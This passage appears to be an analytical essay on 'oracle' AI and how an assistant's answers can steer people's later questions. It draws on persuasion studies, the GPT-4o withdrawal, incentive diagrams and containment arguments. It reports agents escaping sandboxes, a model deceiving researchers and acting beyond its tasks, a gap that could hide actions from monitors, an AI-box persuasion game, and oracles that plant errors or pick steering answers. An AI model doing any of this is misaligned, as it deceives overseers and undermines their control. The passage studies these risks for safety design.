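An assistant can also change what people ask by changing what they believe. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured how well current systems persuade people in four experiments with 6,923 participants (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In most of the experiments, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

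The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the issues in advance and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved participants 4.6 points further still. When 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions of coaching against the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

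The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This supports the idea of restricting an oracle to short answers, but the restricted AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. The experiment also can't show whether length or speed mattered more, because the researchers changed both together.

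The AI's normal replies contained about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. This is a problem for designs such as Cohen and colleagues' boxed agent, in which a human operator has to reward an answer before anyone knows whether it is true.

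Persuasion also affected how much people donated. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and an AI raised it by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

These effects mostly wore off. When 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI. If so, an adviser's lasting influence would depend on reuse, and limiting consultations would protect people even if each answer remained just as persuasive.

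The researchers told their AI systems to persuade, which ordinary assistants usually aren't trying to do, and paid volunteers to talk with the systems, typically for 14 minutes. They measured opinions and donations but did not establish how much a change of opinion affects the next question a person asks.

### Reliance in ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, looked for harmful influence in ordinary use. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, without people reading the transcripts. The models checked whether a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement, or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations about relationships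 and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of any type.

In some of these conversations, one answer led to the next question. One group of people asked for complete romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next instruction. The assistant also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Each script led to a new situation that the user needed another script to handle. In the most extreme cases of reliance, people consulted the assistant before almost every action, asking, for example, whether to shower or eat first.

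In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But ratings were much lower when users had already acted on the advice and showed signs of regret. This is a problem for any company that trains on ratings, because a user who gives a thumbs-up and later regrets sending the message may never return to change the rating.

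These results have several weaknesses. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The main classifier came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but that is a fairly loose standard when there are only four severity levels. Most importantly for the question of reuse, the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether people who relied on the assistant came back more often afterwards.

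A developer can write a rule against fostering reliance into the document that describes how its assistant should behave, but the rule will have little effect if training rewards the opposite. To test part of this, Sharma and colleagues examined a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best answer from larger and larger selections. If the preference model discouraged answers that took over the user's judgement, their share of the picks should have fallen as the selections grew, but it hardly changed in either direction.

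The preference model therefore didn't favour these answers as strongly as the users' own ratings might suggest, but it didn't filter them out. The test covered one company's preference model on deliberately difficult prompts, and a finished assistant also goes through other training, so the test can't show how well a complete policy on reliance works.

A better policy would also have to say which reliance is harmful. Patients rightly rely on doctors, and Sharma and colleagues accept that someone in a crisis needs immediate help more than encouragement to decide independently. An assistant that refused to draft any personal message would fail many people who find writing difficult. To distinguish them from people who have stopped trusting their own words, the assistant would often need to remember what a user asked the week before, which a reset after every answer would prevent.

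## Promises to stop using an AI system, and the pressures against keeping them

The people who rely on an assistant also influence whether its operator can withdraw it. A ministry may sincerely promise to stop after ten questions, but it does so before it knows what it will want to ask next. By the time it has asked all ten, a bank may be in trouble, and the oracle may have answered every question well. The ministry can then easily see the benefit of another answer, while the harm that justified the ban is still uncertain.

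Each exception can also look harmless on its own. Suppose every further consultation carries an independent 1% chance of disaster. The ministry can easily defend one more in an emergency, but after 69 exceptions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 50%.

### Who bears the cost of one more answer

Suppose one more consultation is worth 10 to the oracle's owner and causes expected harm of 50, split equally among ten parties, including the owner. The owner gains 10 and bears 5 of the harm, for a net gain of 5, while the other nine parties lose 45 in total. The group as a whole loses 40, but an owner that considers only its own gains and losses will consult the oracle again, even if it judges the danger accurately.

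If all ten parties own oracles and reason the same way, each gains 10 from its own consultation and loses 5 from each of the ten consultations, including its own. Each therefore ends up 40 worse off than if nobody had consulted an oracle. A party that abstains alone ends up 45 worse off, because it gives up its own gain of 10 and still loses 5 from each of the other nine consultations.

Competition can also push an owner to consult its oracle when it would otherwise refuse. If the answer is worth only 3, asking leaves the owner 2 worse off. But if an owner that stopped would lose business worth 4 to a competitor that kept using its own oracle, asking is the smaller loss. A bank in this position might sincerely want a ban on all banks' oracles and still keep using its own until the ban took effect.

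### Dependence and doubt

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy or society that "we dare not turn it off, whatever it does". This could happen without the oracle tricking anyone. Suppose each answer is worth 10 units to a ministry. In the first year, the ministry would give up the oracle if it expected each consultation to cause it more than 10 units of harm. Ten years later, it has dismissed its own forecasters, and each question it can't ask leads to bad decisions that do it another 30 units of harm. It will now tolerate expected harm of up to 40 units per consultation, although the oracle is no safer than before. A ban is therefore easiest to keep before anyone relies on the oracle, but that is also when people have the least evidence that a ban is needed.

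The ministry may also doubt the reasons for the ban, especially if the oracle recommended it, since an oracle scored on its average accuracy may recommend a ban only because it protects that score. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 30% chance that the warning is sound, in which case another consultation would do it 20 units of harm. The expected harm is 6 units, less than the 10 it would gain, so it asks. Even a cautious official who wanted to check the warning would be tempted to ask the oracle to explain it.

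### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The best-documented case of people resisting the loss of an AI system concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and several other models. Consumers got no transition period, and their old conversations opened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, as shown in the release notes reproduced in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025). OpenAI did this partly to spare people a confusing menu of models, so it was a product decision rather than a safety ban.

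OpenAI backed down about a day after the withdrawal. On 8 August its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and watch how much they used it. On 12 August he announced that all paying users had it again and promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Some users had said they were cancelling their subscriptions in protest, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, Altman wrote that it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

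Restoring GPT-4o was easy because OpenAI had never stopped running it. Outside developers could still use it through the API, which connects their software to OpenAI's models. An operator that had deleted its only copy of a model could not have restored it so quickly in response to complaints.

The second time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it gave users 15 days' notice. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure counts all ChatGPT users, it understates GPT-4o's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would be 800,000 people.

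TechRadar reported renewed anger, and Wu found that posts with the hashtag #keep4o peaked around the February retirement over the eight months studied. This time OpenAI went ahead with the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company also retired GPT-5.1 on 11 March, one of the models it had adapted in response to the earlier complaints.

The first withdrawal failed and the second held, even though the second provoked more posts, so the amount of protest can't explain the difference. By the second withdrawal, OpenAI had given notice and improved the replacements, and most users had switched to other models. The second withdrawal probably also put fewer subscriptions at risk. Any of these changes might have made the difference, and one case isn't enough to tell which did.

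Even then, people could still use GPT-4o through the API, although Wu reports that four days after the retirement OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. A reuse ban on GPT-4o would have had to specify whether that version counted as the same model.

### What the users wanted

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work. One person had used it as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice a huge blow. Another had named the model and wished for a chance to say goodbye.

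The lack of choice also seems to have mattered. Lai found 31 posts that used strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 52% of them also spoke of rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice only indirectly or not at all. The first group is very small, and the comparison can't show that being forced caused people to demand rights. But it fits the common observation that people resist an imposed change more than one they can decline. The writer of a Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) had cried all morning and asked to be allowed to choose the earlier model again.

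Wu's larger collection contains 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Among posts with a specific demand, 42% wanted OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or keep it available, and 46% wanted the company to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, which suggests that most of these people were not looking for a substitute. The sorting is less certain because GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, did most of it. Wu has so far compared its results with a human coder's on only 200 posts, and only for the reasons people gave. Both studies cover people who cared enough to post, who may differ from the many users who didn't.

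None of this shows that GPT-4o tried to stay in service. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can influence its users to actively oppose its retirement. A selection loop that favours warm replies could cause this without the model aiming for it. The studies of #keep4o examined public posts, not users' conversations with the model, so they can't show whether it encouraged anyone to protest.

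GPT-4o's manner may have contributed to the anger over its loss. But people have also campaigned against changes to Twitter's feed and to access on Reddit, and neither service acted like a friend to its users. Some of the anger about GPT-4o would probably have followed the loss of any tool that people had built into their work.

### Pauses and pledges at AI companies

AI developers have also made promises about their own conduct. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer stop if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Rivalry makes such promises hard to keep, because a developer that stops alone falls behind and may not reduce the danger much if others carry on.

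OpenAI briefly paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in its software, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September pause began (ANI, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

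In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock-market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

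These decisions mostly concerned building or selling a model, whereas a reuse ban takes away something people already use. GPT-6.1 Astra had no public following to protest its loss, and OpenAI still had other models to sell. According to Gangwar, OpenAI had launched two of them, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, while its most advanced training was on hold.

During the September pause, OpenAI also stopped running its frontier models for its own purposes, which was closer to a reuse ban. It gave up its best systems for 11 days after an alarming incident, despite strong commercial reasons to continue. But it expected to get them back, and it decided for itself when the repairs were good enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier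 that year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Taking the decision away from the owner

A custodian outside the company could hold the only working copy of the oracle. In the example with ten parties, if one of the other nine were the custodian, it would lose 5 from another consultation and gain nothing, so it would refuse. But the owner could pay it to agree. If the answer were worth 12 to the owner, a payment of 6 would leave both of them 1 ahead after their own losses of 5, while the remaining eight parties would lose 40 in total. The custodian must therefore either be bound by a rule against such payments or have no connection with the owner at all.

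If each of the nine held a key and all nine keys were required, the owner would have to compensate every party it harmed, at a total cost of 45. The owner would also bear 5 of the harm itself, so it would gain from asking only if the answer was worth more than 50, the full expected harm. But any single key-holder could block a useful consultation or demand most of the benefit for agreeing to it.

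Having several key-holders can also make persuasion harder, depending on the voting rule. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, talked three of five human gatekeepers into releasing him. Five games are too few to give a reliable rate, but suppose each of five key-holders independently has a 60% chance of being persuaded. If all five must agree, the oracle succeeds about 8% of the time. If a majority is enough, it succeeds about 68% of the time, which is worse than the 60% with a single key-holder. As with a vote on questions, though, the key-holders are unlikely to be independent.

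Requiring unanimity can block a justified consultation in a real emergency. If each of the five key-holders independently has a 90% chance of recognising that a consultation is worth the risk, all five will approve it only 59% of the time.

The law can change the owner's gains and losses directly. In the original example, the expected fine must exceed the 5 that the owner gains, so if inspectors catch one secret consultation in five, the fine must exceed 25. Making the owner pay for the damage would be a stronger deterrent if the owner could pay in full, because the expected harm to the other parties is 45. But suppose the expected harm of 50 comes from a 1% chance of a loss of 5,000. An owner that could pay no more than 400 would expect to pay only 4 in damages and would still come out 1 ahead. Regulators therefore have to prevent or punish the consultation itself when it risks a rare disaster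 that the owner could never pay for. They also need authority over the owner, which a national law doesn't give them if the owner can move the oracle abroad.

Rivals could instead agree to stop together. If ten owners all abstain, each does 40 better than if they all continue. Suppose they promise to resume for good as soon as anyone cheats. An owner who cheats gains 5 now but loses 40 in every later round, so keeping the promise is better as long as *g*, the weight an owner gives the next round relative to the current one, exceeds 1/9. Even fairly impatient owners would therefore do better to keep it, provided the others would find out about cheating. They might not, because a single question to an existing oracle may leave no trace outside the building, whereas a large training run needs a data centre full of chips.

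Rivals might at least agree on what they were regulating. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that groups with opposed values could all define a safe oracle as a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. They would be much less likely to agree on the values of an AI that acts for itself. But the same paper is pessimistic about persuading the world to give up AI research, and recent experience gives that view some support. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said it would make sense to pace development, but describes them as in a heated battle to build more advanced models.

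### The case for keeping reuse possible

A ban also deprives people of useful answers. Some people who protested the loss of GPT-4o said it had eased their depression or kept a business going. These benefits are self-reported, but a regulator can't dismiss them. Willison cites Professor Casey Fiesler's observation that even a justified change can hurt people. Perhaps a chatbot should be more careful about giving life advice, but someone who already relies on it for that advice may suffer if it stops without warning.

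The stronger objection is that a ban can make an earlier answer more dangerous, because nobody can ask a follow-up question to check it. Suppose the ministry's tenth answer recommends closing a bank, and there is a 10% chance that it contains a mistake that would do 100 units of harm. A follow-up question that would catch 80% of such mistakes prevents 8 units of expected harm. If asking again would itself do 5 units of expected harm in total, the ban leaves everyone 3 units worse off, but if it would do 50, the ban is clearly right. The ministry would need a rough estimate of that harm to decide whether to ban further questions, and with a new type of oracle it might not have one.

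A custodian could store a sealed copy of the oracle instead of deleting it, and release it only under conditions agreed on beforehand. But as GPT-4o's quick return showed, people who want a system back have reason to keep pressing for it while it can be restored. Notice and a gradual handover might reduce that pressure. Wu recommends both, along with ways to carry established uses over to the replacement, and Lai suggests archives or optional access to old models. These measures suit a chatbot better than an oracle that is too dangerous to consult again, since the ban is meant to end optional access to the old model.

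An exception for corrections would let the ministry present almost any new question as a correction of an old answer. It would also give an oracle that values later scores a reason to leave a noticeable mistake in its tenth answer, so that officials had to consult it again. Human forecasters or an independently built system could check the answer without rewarding the oracle for its mistake, but the ministry would have to keep paying for them through the years when the oracle seemed to make them unnecessary.

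## Why influence through the questioner is hard to rule out

Quotas, fines and custodians limit how often people consult an oracle, but each answer can still change what they ask next. The strictest remedy would be to require that the next question be statistically independent of the answer, meaning that the probability of each possible question would not depend on what the oracle had said.

Advice is useful when it changes decisions, and it should also change the decision about what to ask next. Suppose a health ministry asks an oracle whether a town's water is safe. If the answer is yes, it will next ask about hospital beds, and if the answer is no, it will ask where the contamination comes from. Making the next question independent of the answer would require the ministry to ask about hospital beds even after learning that the water was unsafe. A list of questions fixed in advance achieves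 this, but only by preventing officials from reacting to what they learn. An oracle could also achieve it by giving answers too vague to act on.

Statistical independence between the oracle's answers and the ministry's later questions is a poor measure of influence. During a measles outbreak, both may mention measles only because of the outbreak. An answer influences a later question if a different answer would have led to a different question. Allowing only a small amount of influence wouldn't help either, since a single yes or no can determine whether officials go to a contaminated well.

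### Removing the incentive

A more practical standard allows influence but forbids any incentive to steer. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect a system's decision to the things it affects and to its reward. In an oracle's diagram, arrows run from the answer to its own score, from the answer to the next question, and from that question to the next score. If the oracle's objective includes the next score, a path runs from the answer to the reward through the next question. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if such a path passes through that variable.

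To find out whether the incentive exists in a particular case, their definition changes one thing at a time. In the finance ministry example, the honest answer scores 1 and leads to a question worth 0.5, while the slanted answer scores 0.9 and leads to a question worth 1. Suppose the oracle could keep the honest answer's score but get the question that the slanted answer would have produced. Its expected total would change from

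1 + 0.5*g* to 1 + *g*

The difference is 0.5*g*, so the incentive exists whenever *g* is above 0. At *g* = 0.1 the oracle still answers honestly, because it would lose more than it gained by slanting its answer. The diagram alone can't show whether the incentive is strong enough to change the answer, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't compare the strengths of different incentives.

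Under an older definition, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, a system had an incentive to change anything it would benefit from changing, even if it had no way to change it. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The newer definition also requires that the system be able to affect the thing.

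The standard works best when designers can remove an arrow. Rewarding one answer at a time takes the next score out of the objective, and fixing the questions in advance removes the arrow from the answer to the next question. The counterfactual oracle's random device removes the arrow from the answer to the reward when people read the answer, and removes the arrow from the answer to the world when nobody reads it. Designers can check this on paper before building anything.

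Sometimes an oracle's score has to cover a whole consultation, and officials have to be free to choose their questions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose calculating the reward as if one causal effect were missing, which here would be the effect of the oracle's answer on the next question. The scorer would work out which question the ministry would have asked after some default response, such as silence, and use the expected score on that question. If that score is *s*, the honest answer totals 1 + *gs* and the slanted one 0.9 + *gs*, so the honest answer scores 0.1 more whatever the value of *g*.

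This removes the agent's motive to cause the change without forbidding the change. In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. If designers calculate the reward as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains the agent nothing, so it goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way. An oracle built like this would answer whatever question came next, but wouldn't count on getting an easy one while writing its current answer.

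### Effects that nobody intended

An oracle without an incentive to steer may still steer by accident, and the definition deliberately does not cover such side effects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore also require that whatever the system has no incentive to control be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under any amount of fumbling.

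They tested their method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, where it slowed the change in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But even a recommender that chose articles at random changed those interests somewhat, because simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Officials may react to answers in the same way. If they tend to ask more about any subject an answer mentions, an oracle with no motives could narrow a ministry's attention over a few years.

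Side effects can also look just like deliberate steering. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, examine a redesign of a recommender that rewards it for the clicks a user would have made with their original opinions. A commenter on their post gave an example in which the redesign changes what the recommender shows. Suppose a user is shown up to five links in sequence and leaves at the first one they don't click. They click each cat link with probability 50%. They click the first panda link with probability 40%, but after reading it they love pandas and click all the rest. Five panda links average 2 clicks and five cat links about 0.97, so an ordinary recommender shows pandas. The redesigned one calculates clicks as if the user's opinion had not changed, which gives pandas only 0.66, so it shows cats.

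Armstrong and Gorman give the example of a mobile game whose matching program pairs new players with stronger opponents who carry an expensive sword. The new player loses, overrates the sword and buys it. A proposed redesign rewards the program for what the player would have bought with their original opinion of the swords. This solves the problem if that opinion changes independently of everything else the player learns. But if the matches that teach players the most about the game also mislead them about the swords, the program can learn to choose those matches, much as it would if it were rewarded for misleading them. The researchers who proposed the redesign agreed that a system with no incentive to influence people can still influence them.

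A causal diagram can also miss an influence by leaving out an arrow. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) explain that their diagrams treat a system as an agent that acts as if it were maximising a given reward, and that a diagram is accurate only if it gets the causal relationships right. If there is a selection loop, a path runs through the company's decisions and the next question, but it appears only in a diagram that covers more than a single consultation.

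### Comparing the next question with silence

A second standard ignores motives and looks at the questions themselves. It requires the ministry to ask roughly what it would have asked if the oracle had stayed silent. If *p*(*q*) is the chance of question *q* after the answer and *p*₀(*q*) is its chance after silence, one measure of the departure is

½ × the sum of |*p*(*q*) − *p*₀(*q*)| over all questions

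This is 0 if the answer makes no difference and 1 if it changes the next question completely.

The standard works well when people have already settled what they want. Someone who says goodbye to a companion chatbot wasn't going to ask anything more, so a hint that makes them ask another question is a clear departure from what they would have done. A similar comparison has worked in simulated recommenders. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences, then scored the recommendations by three sets of preferences.

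| Preferences used for scoring | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users developed with the recommender | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained without the penalty did well only when judged by the preferences it had produced. Adding the penalty reduced that apparent success somewhat but made the recommendations much better by the other two standards. The users were simulated, and their preferences changed according to rules the researchers chose.

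Good advice from an oracle can get the worst score. Suppose the health ministry would have had a 90% chance of asking about hospital beds and a 10% chance of asking about vaccines. The oracle warns of a contaminated vaccine batch, and the chances become 5% and 95%. The departure is 0.85, while an answer that told the ministry nothing new would score 0. An oracle penalised for departures therefore has a reason to leave out the warning, or to add something reassuring so that officials go back to asking about beds.

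Silence isn't neutral either, since officials who get no answer may ask what went wrong. It also isn't obvious which kind of silence should be the baseline. If the scorer compares each answer only with silence on that occasion, fifty answers with a permitted departure of 0.02 each could together change the ministry's questions completely. If the comparison is with a ministry that never consulted the oracle, the scorer has to estimate what would have happened over years without it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt point out that experiments alone can't generally establish such effects beyond a single step, although a simulation can.

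For a single step, the counterfactual oracle's rare erasures would provide some evidence of what officials ask when no answer arrives. But knowing that a device has hidden an answer is not quite the same as never having asked.

### Changes people would approve of

A third standard permits any change that the questioner would endorse on reflection, knowing how the answer had affected them and what else the oracle could truthfully have said. This comes closest to what people want from an adviser. The vaccine warning easily meets this standard, because any sensible minister would be glad to have stopped asking about beds. The companion chatbot's empty hint does not, because it got a response by exploiting curiosity.

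The standard is harder to apply when the answers change what the questioner cares about. Suppose a health minister cares mostly about waiting times and, after a year of the oracle's answers, cares mostly about preventing disease. The minister would have rejected this switch beforehand but endorses it afterward. If the standard uses the later values, an oracle can pass by producing a minister who approves of what it did. If it uses the earlier values, the minister can never learn to care about anything new. If it requires approval under both, it forbids a change that a good adviser may have brought about.

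*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models problems of this type, in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can influence how it changes. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and concludes that each either may allow undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. A better definition may still exist, but this result suggests that the difficulty with the minister isn't just due to careless wording.

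The minister also can't reflect properly on the oracle's choice of answer without knowing the alternatives, and the oracle may be the only system able to list them. The minister would then have to trust that list too. The timing of the reflection also matters, because people who approve of advice at first may not still approve after acting on it, as the ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest.

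The three standards might be more useful together than separately. Designers could remove the incentive to influence the questioner from the oracle's objective, then use a large departure from the expected question as an alarm. A panel that hadn't read the earlier answers could examine the flagged cases and decide whether each change was welcome. The panel would approve the vaccine warning in minutes and could spend its time on slow changes in what the ministry cares about, provided the alarm measured change over years as well as from one answer to the next.

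### What accuracy leaves open

Even a perfectly accurate oracle could choose which true answer to give. Suppose the health ministry asks why measles cases rose last year. The oracle could truthfully say that vaccination fell in three districts, or that most of the cases came from a single outbreak at a boarding school. After hearing the first answer, the ministry asks how to persuade parents to vaccinate their children, whereas after the second it asks how schools should isolate sick pupils. A scorer who checks only whether the answer is true gives both full marks, even though the ministry's policy may depend on which one it received.

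If there are eight equally good answers to a question, choosing among them takes three bits. Over twenty questions that makes 60 bits of choice that the score for accuracy doesn't govern, or

8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁸

possible series of answers, all with the same score. This is an upper limit on steering, since several answers may lead to the same next question. If each group of eight leads to only two different questions, the oracle controls 20 bits, which still allows about a million different courses of inquiry.

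Sixty bits are only about six words of English, but the oracle can steer the questioner without a hidden message. It only has to choose, from several true answers, the one that furthers its goal, and a reward for accuracy would never correct that choice.

An oracle with no wishes about later questions still has to choose how to answer, and habits from training will determine that choice. Selection can shape those habits. If a company compares 1,000 equally accurate versions and keeps the one that brings the most people back, that round of selection can supply up to about ten bits of information about what brings them back, and six rounds could supply up to about 60.

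Asking for all eight explanations at once can make the problem worse. They can be listed in 40,320 orders, so the oracle would have about 15 bits of choice per question instead of three. Requiring alphabetical order would remove the choice of order, but the oracle would still choose the wording. Alternatively, a separate program could pick one of the eight at random. The oracle would then lose control of the pick unless it could also influence what went on the list, but the ministry's next question would depend on chance.

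### Practising with chess advisers

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) propose studying untrustworthy advice on a small scale. A chess player would receive advice from a much stronger program whose hidden goal was to make the player either win or lose. The player would know the probability of each goal, and the losing goal would be likely enough that always following the advice was worse than always ignoring it. Developers would train the player and both types of adviser together through millions of games, and people could later replace the player.

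Miller and colleagues' proposed experiment could show how likely an adviser must be to be friendly before players will listen to it. They would consider a threshold of 40% worse news for oracles than one of 20%. To test whether the advice made a difference, players would commit to a move before hearing it and could then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser had suggested. The researchers would also vary the length of the messages and let some players ask questions, so they could study question steering directly.

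Chess moves can also be equally accurate answers. With perfect play on both sides, several moves may lead to a draw, but some of the resulting positions are easy for a person to handle and others are full of traps. Miller and colleagues make this point about putting pressure on an opponent, but it also applies to the player being advised. A hostile adviser could recommend only sound moves for thirty turns and still lead the player into a position they couldn't manage without help.

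A simpler game in the same paper shows when good advice proves good intentions. The player opens two of many doors, one at a time, and the adviser names a door before each choice. One door hides a large prize, another a small one, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser names the door with the large prize first. A hostile one never would, because the trust it gained couldn't make up for giving away the prize. This changes if another door hides a trap that works only when opened second. If the large prize is worth 10 and the trap takes away 30, a hostile adviser will give up the prize so that the player trusts its advice about the second door. The player then learns nothing about the adviser's intentions from the first answer. Similarly, an oracle's record of accurate answers is reassuring only if the oracle couldn't gain more from a later deception than it gave up by answering accurately.

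The paper is a proposal and reports no trained advisers or games. If researchers carried it out, the results would be easier to interpret than results from a ministry, because a chess game has a clear winner. Applying them to a government would require caution, because there is no clear way to judge the outcome when an oracle has changed what the government cares about.

### What no general test can do

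Alfonseca and colleagues made a broader argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). It builds on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect test for harm, which could correctly report whether running any program on any input would hurt people. Adding a harmful instruction to the end of a harmless program creates a new program that does harm if and only if the original one stops. The test would therefore reveal whether any given harmless program stops, which Turing showed to be impossible, so no perfect test can exist.

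The proof is sound, but it only rules out a test that is right about every possible program. The same reasoning shows that no general test can determine whether a program will ever print the number 7, yet engineers can easily prove that a particular program, such as one that prints only "yes" or "no", never will. Designers of an oracle can likewise choose a design simple enough to analyse and reject any they can't verify, though this means rejecting some harmless designs. The argument is stronger against a system that writes and runs its own programs, since its behaviour then includes whatever those programs do.

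If the oracle can give only a limited number of short answers, ruling out influence is no longer impossible in principle, but it may still take a lot of computation. Twenty questions with eight possible answers each have 2⁶⁰ possible records. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would finish in about 37 years. It would also need an exact model of how officials respond to each record. Nobody has one, and for an oracle with a small set of answers, that is a more serious obstacle than anything in Turing's proof.

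### How the designs compare

The table compares the five main designs by the three routes through which an answer can affect later questions.

| Design | Deliberate steering | Side effects | Selection loop | Main assumption | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse ban | Ends with the last permitted answer; earlier answers remain exposed | End for this oracle, but its last answer can shape questions to others | Can continue through successors | Someone enforces the ban and can say what counts as the same oracle | No follow-up questions or corrections |
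| Reset, with a reward for one answer | No incentive, though ties remain | Remain | Remains | The oracle places no value on the scores of its restored copies | Officials must explain the background every time |
| Counterfactual oracle | No incentive if nothing after the episode counts | Remain | Remains | Nobody asks again after an erasure, and a machine can score the answer | Some answers disappear, and forecasts leave out readers' reactions |
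| Low-bandwidth oracle | No incentive if each question has its own reward; few answers to choose from | Smaller for each answer | Remains, with less to select | Every listed answer is safe, and reading the best one doesn't make another better | No explanations or unexpected ideas |
| Effect-blind predictor | No incentive if training works as intended | Remain | Blocked only if developers never select versions by what happens after release | Training doesn't produce hidden goals by accident | Forecasts may miss readers' reactions, or a filter may withhold them |

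Designers could combine several rows of the table. For example, developers who never look at how often customers return could reward a low-bandwidth predictor one question at a time. The predictor would then have little incentive or ability to steer its questioners. But it would give no explanations, and its developers couldn't use complaints about its published answers to choose a better version.
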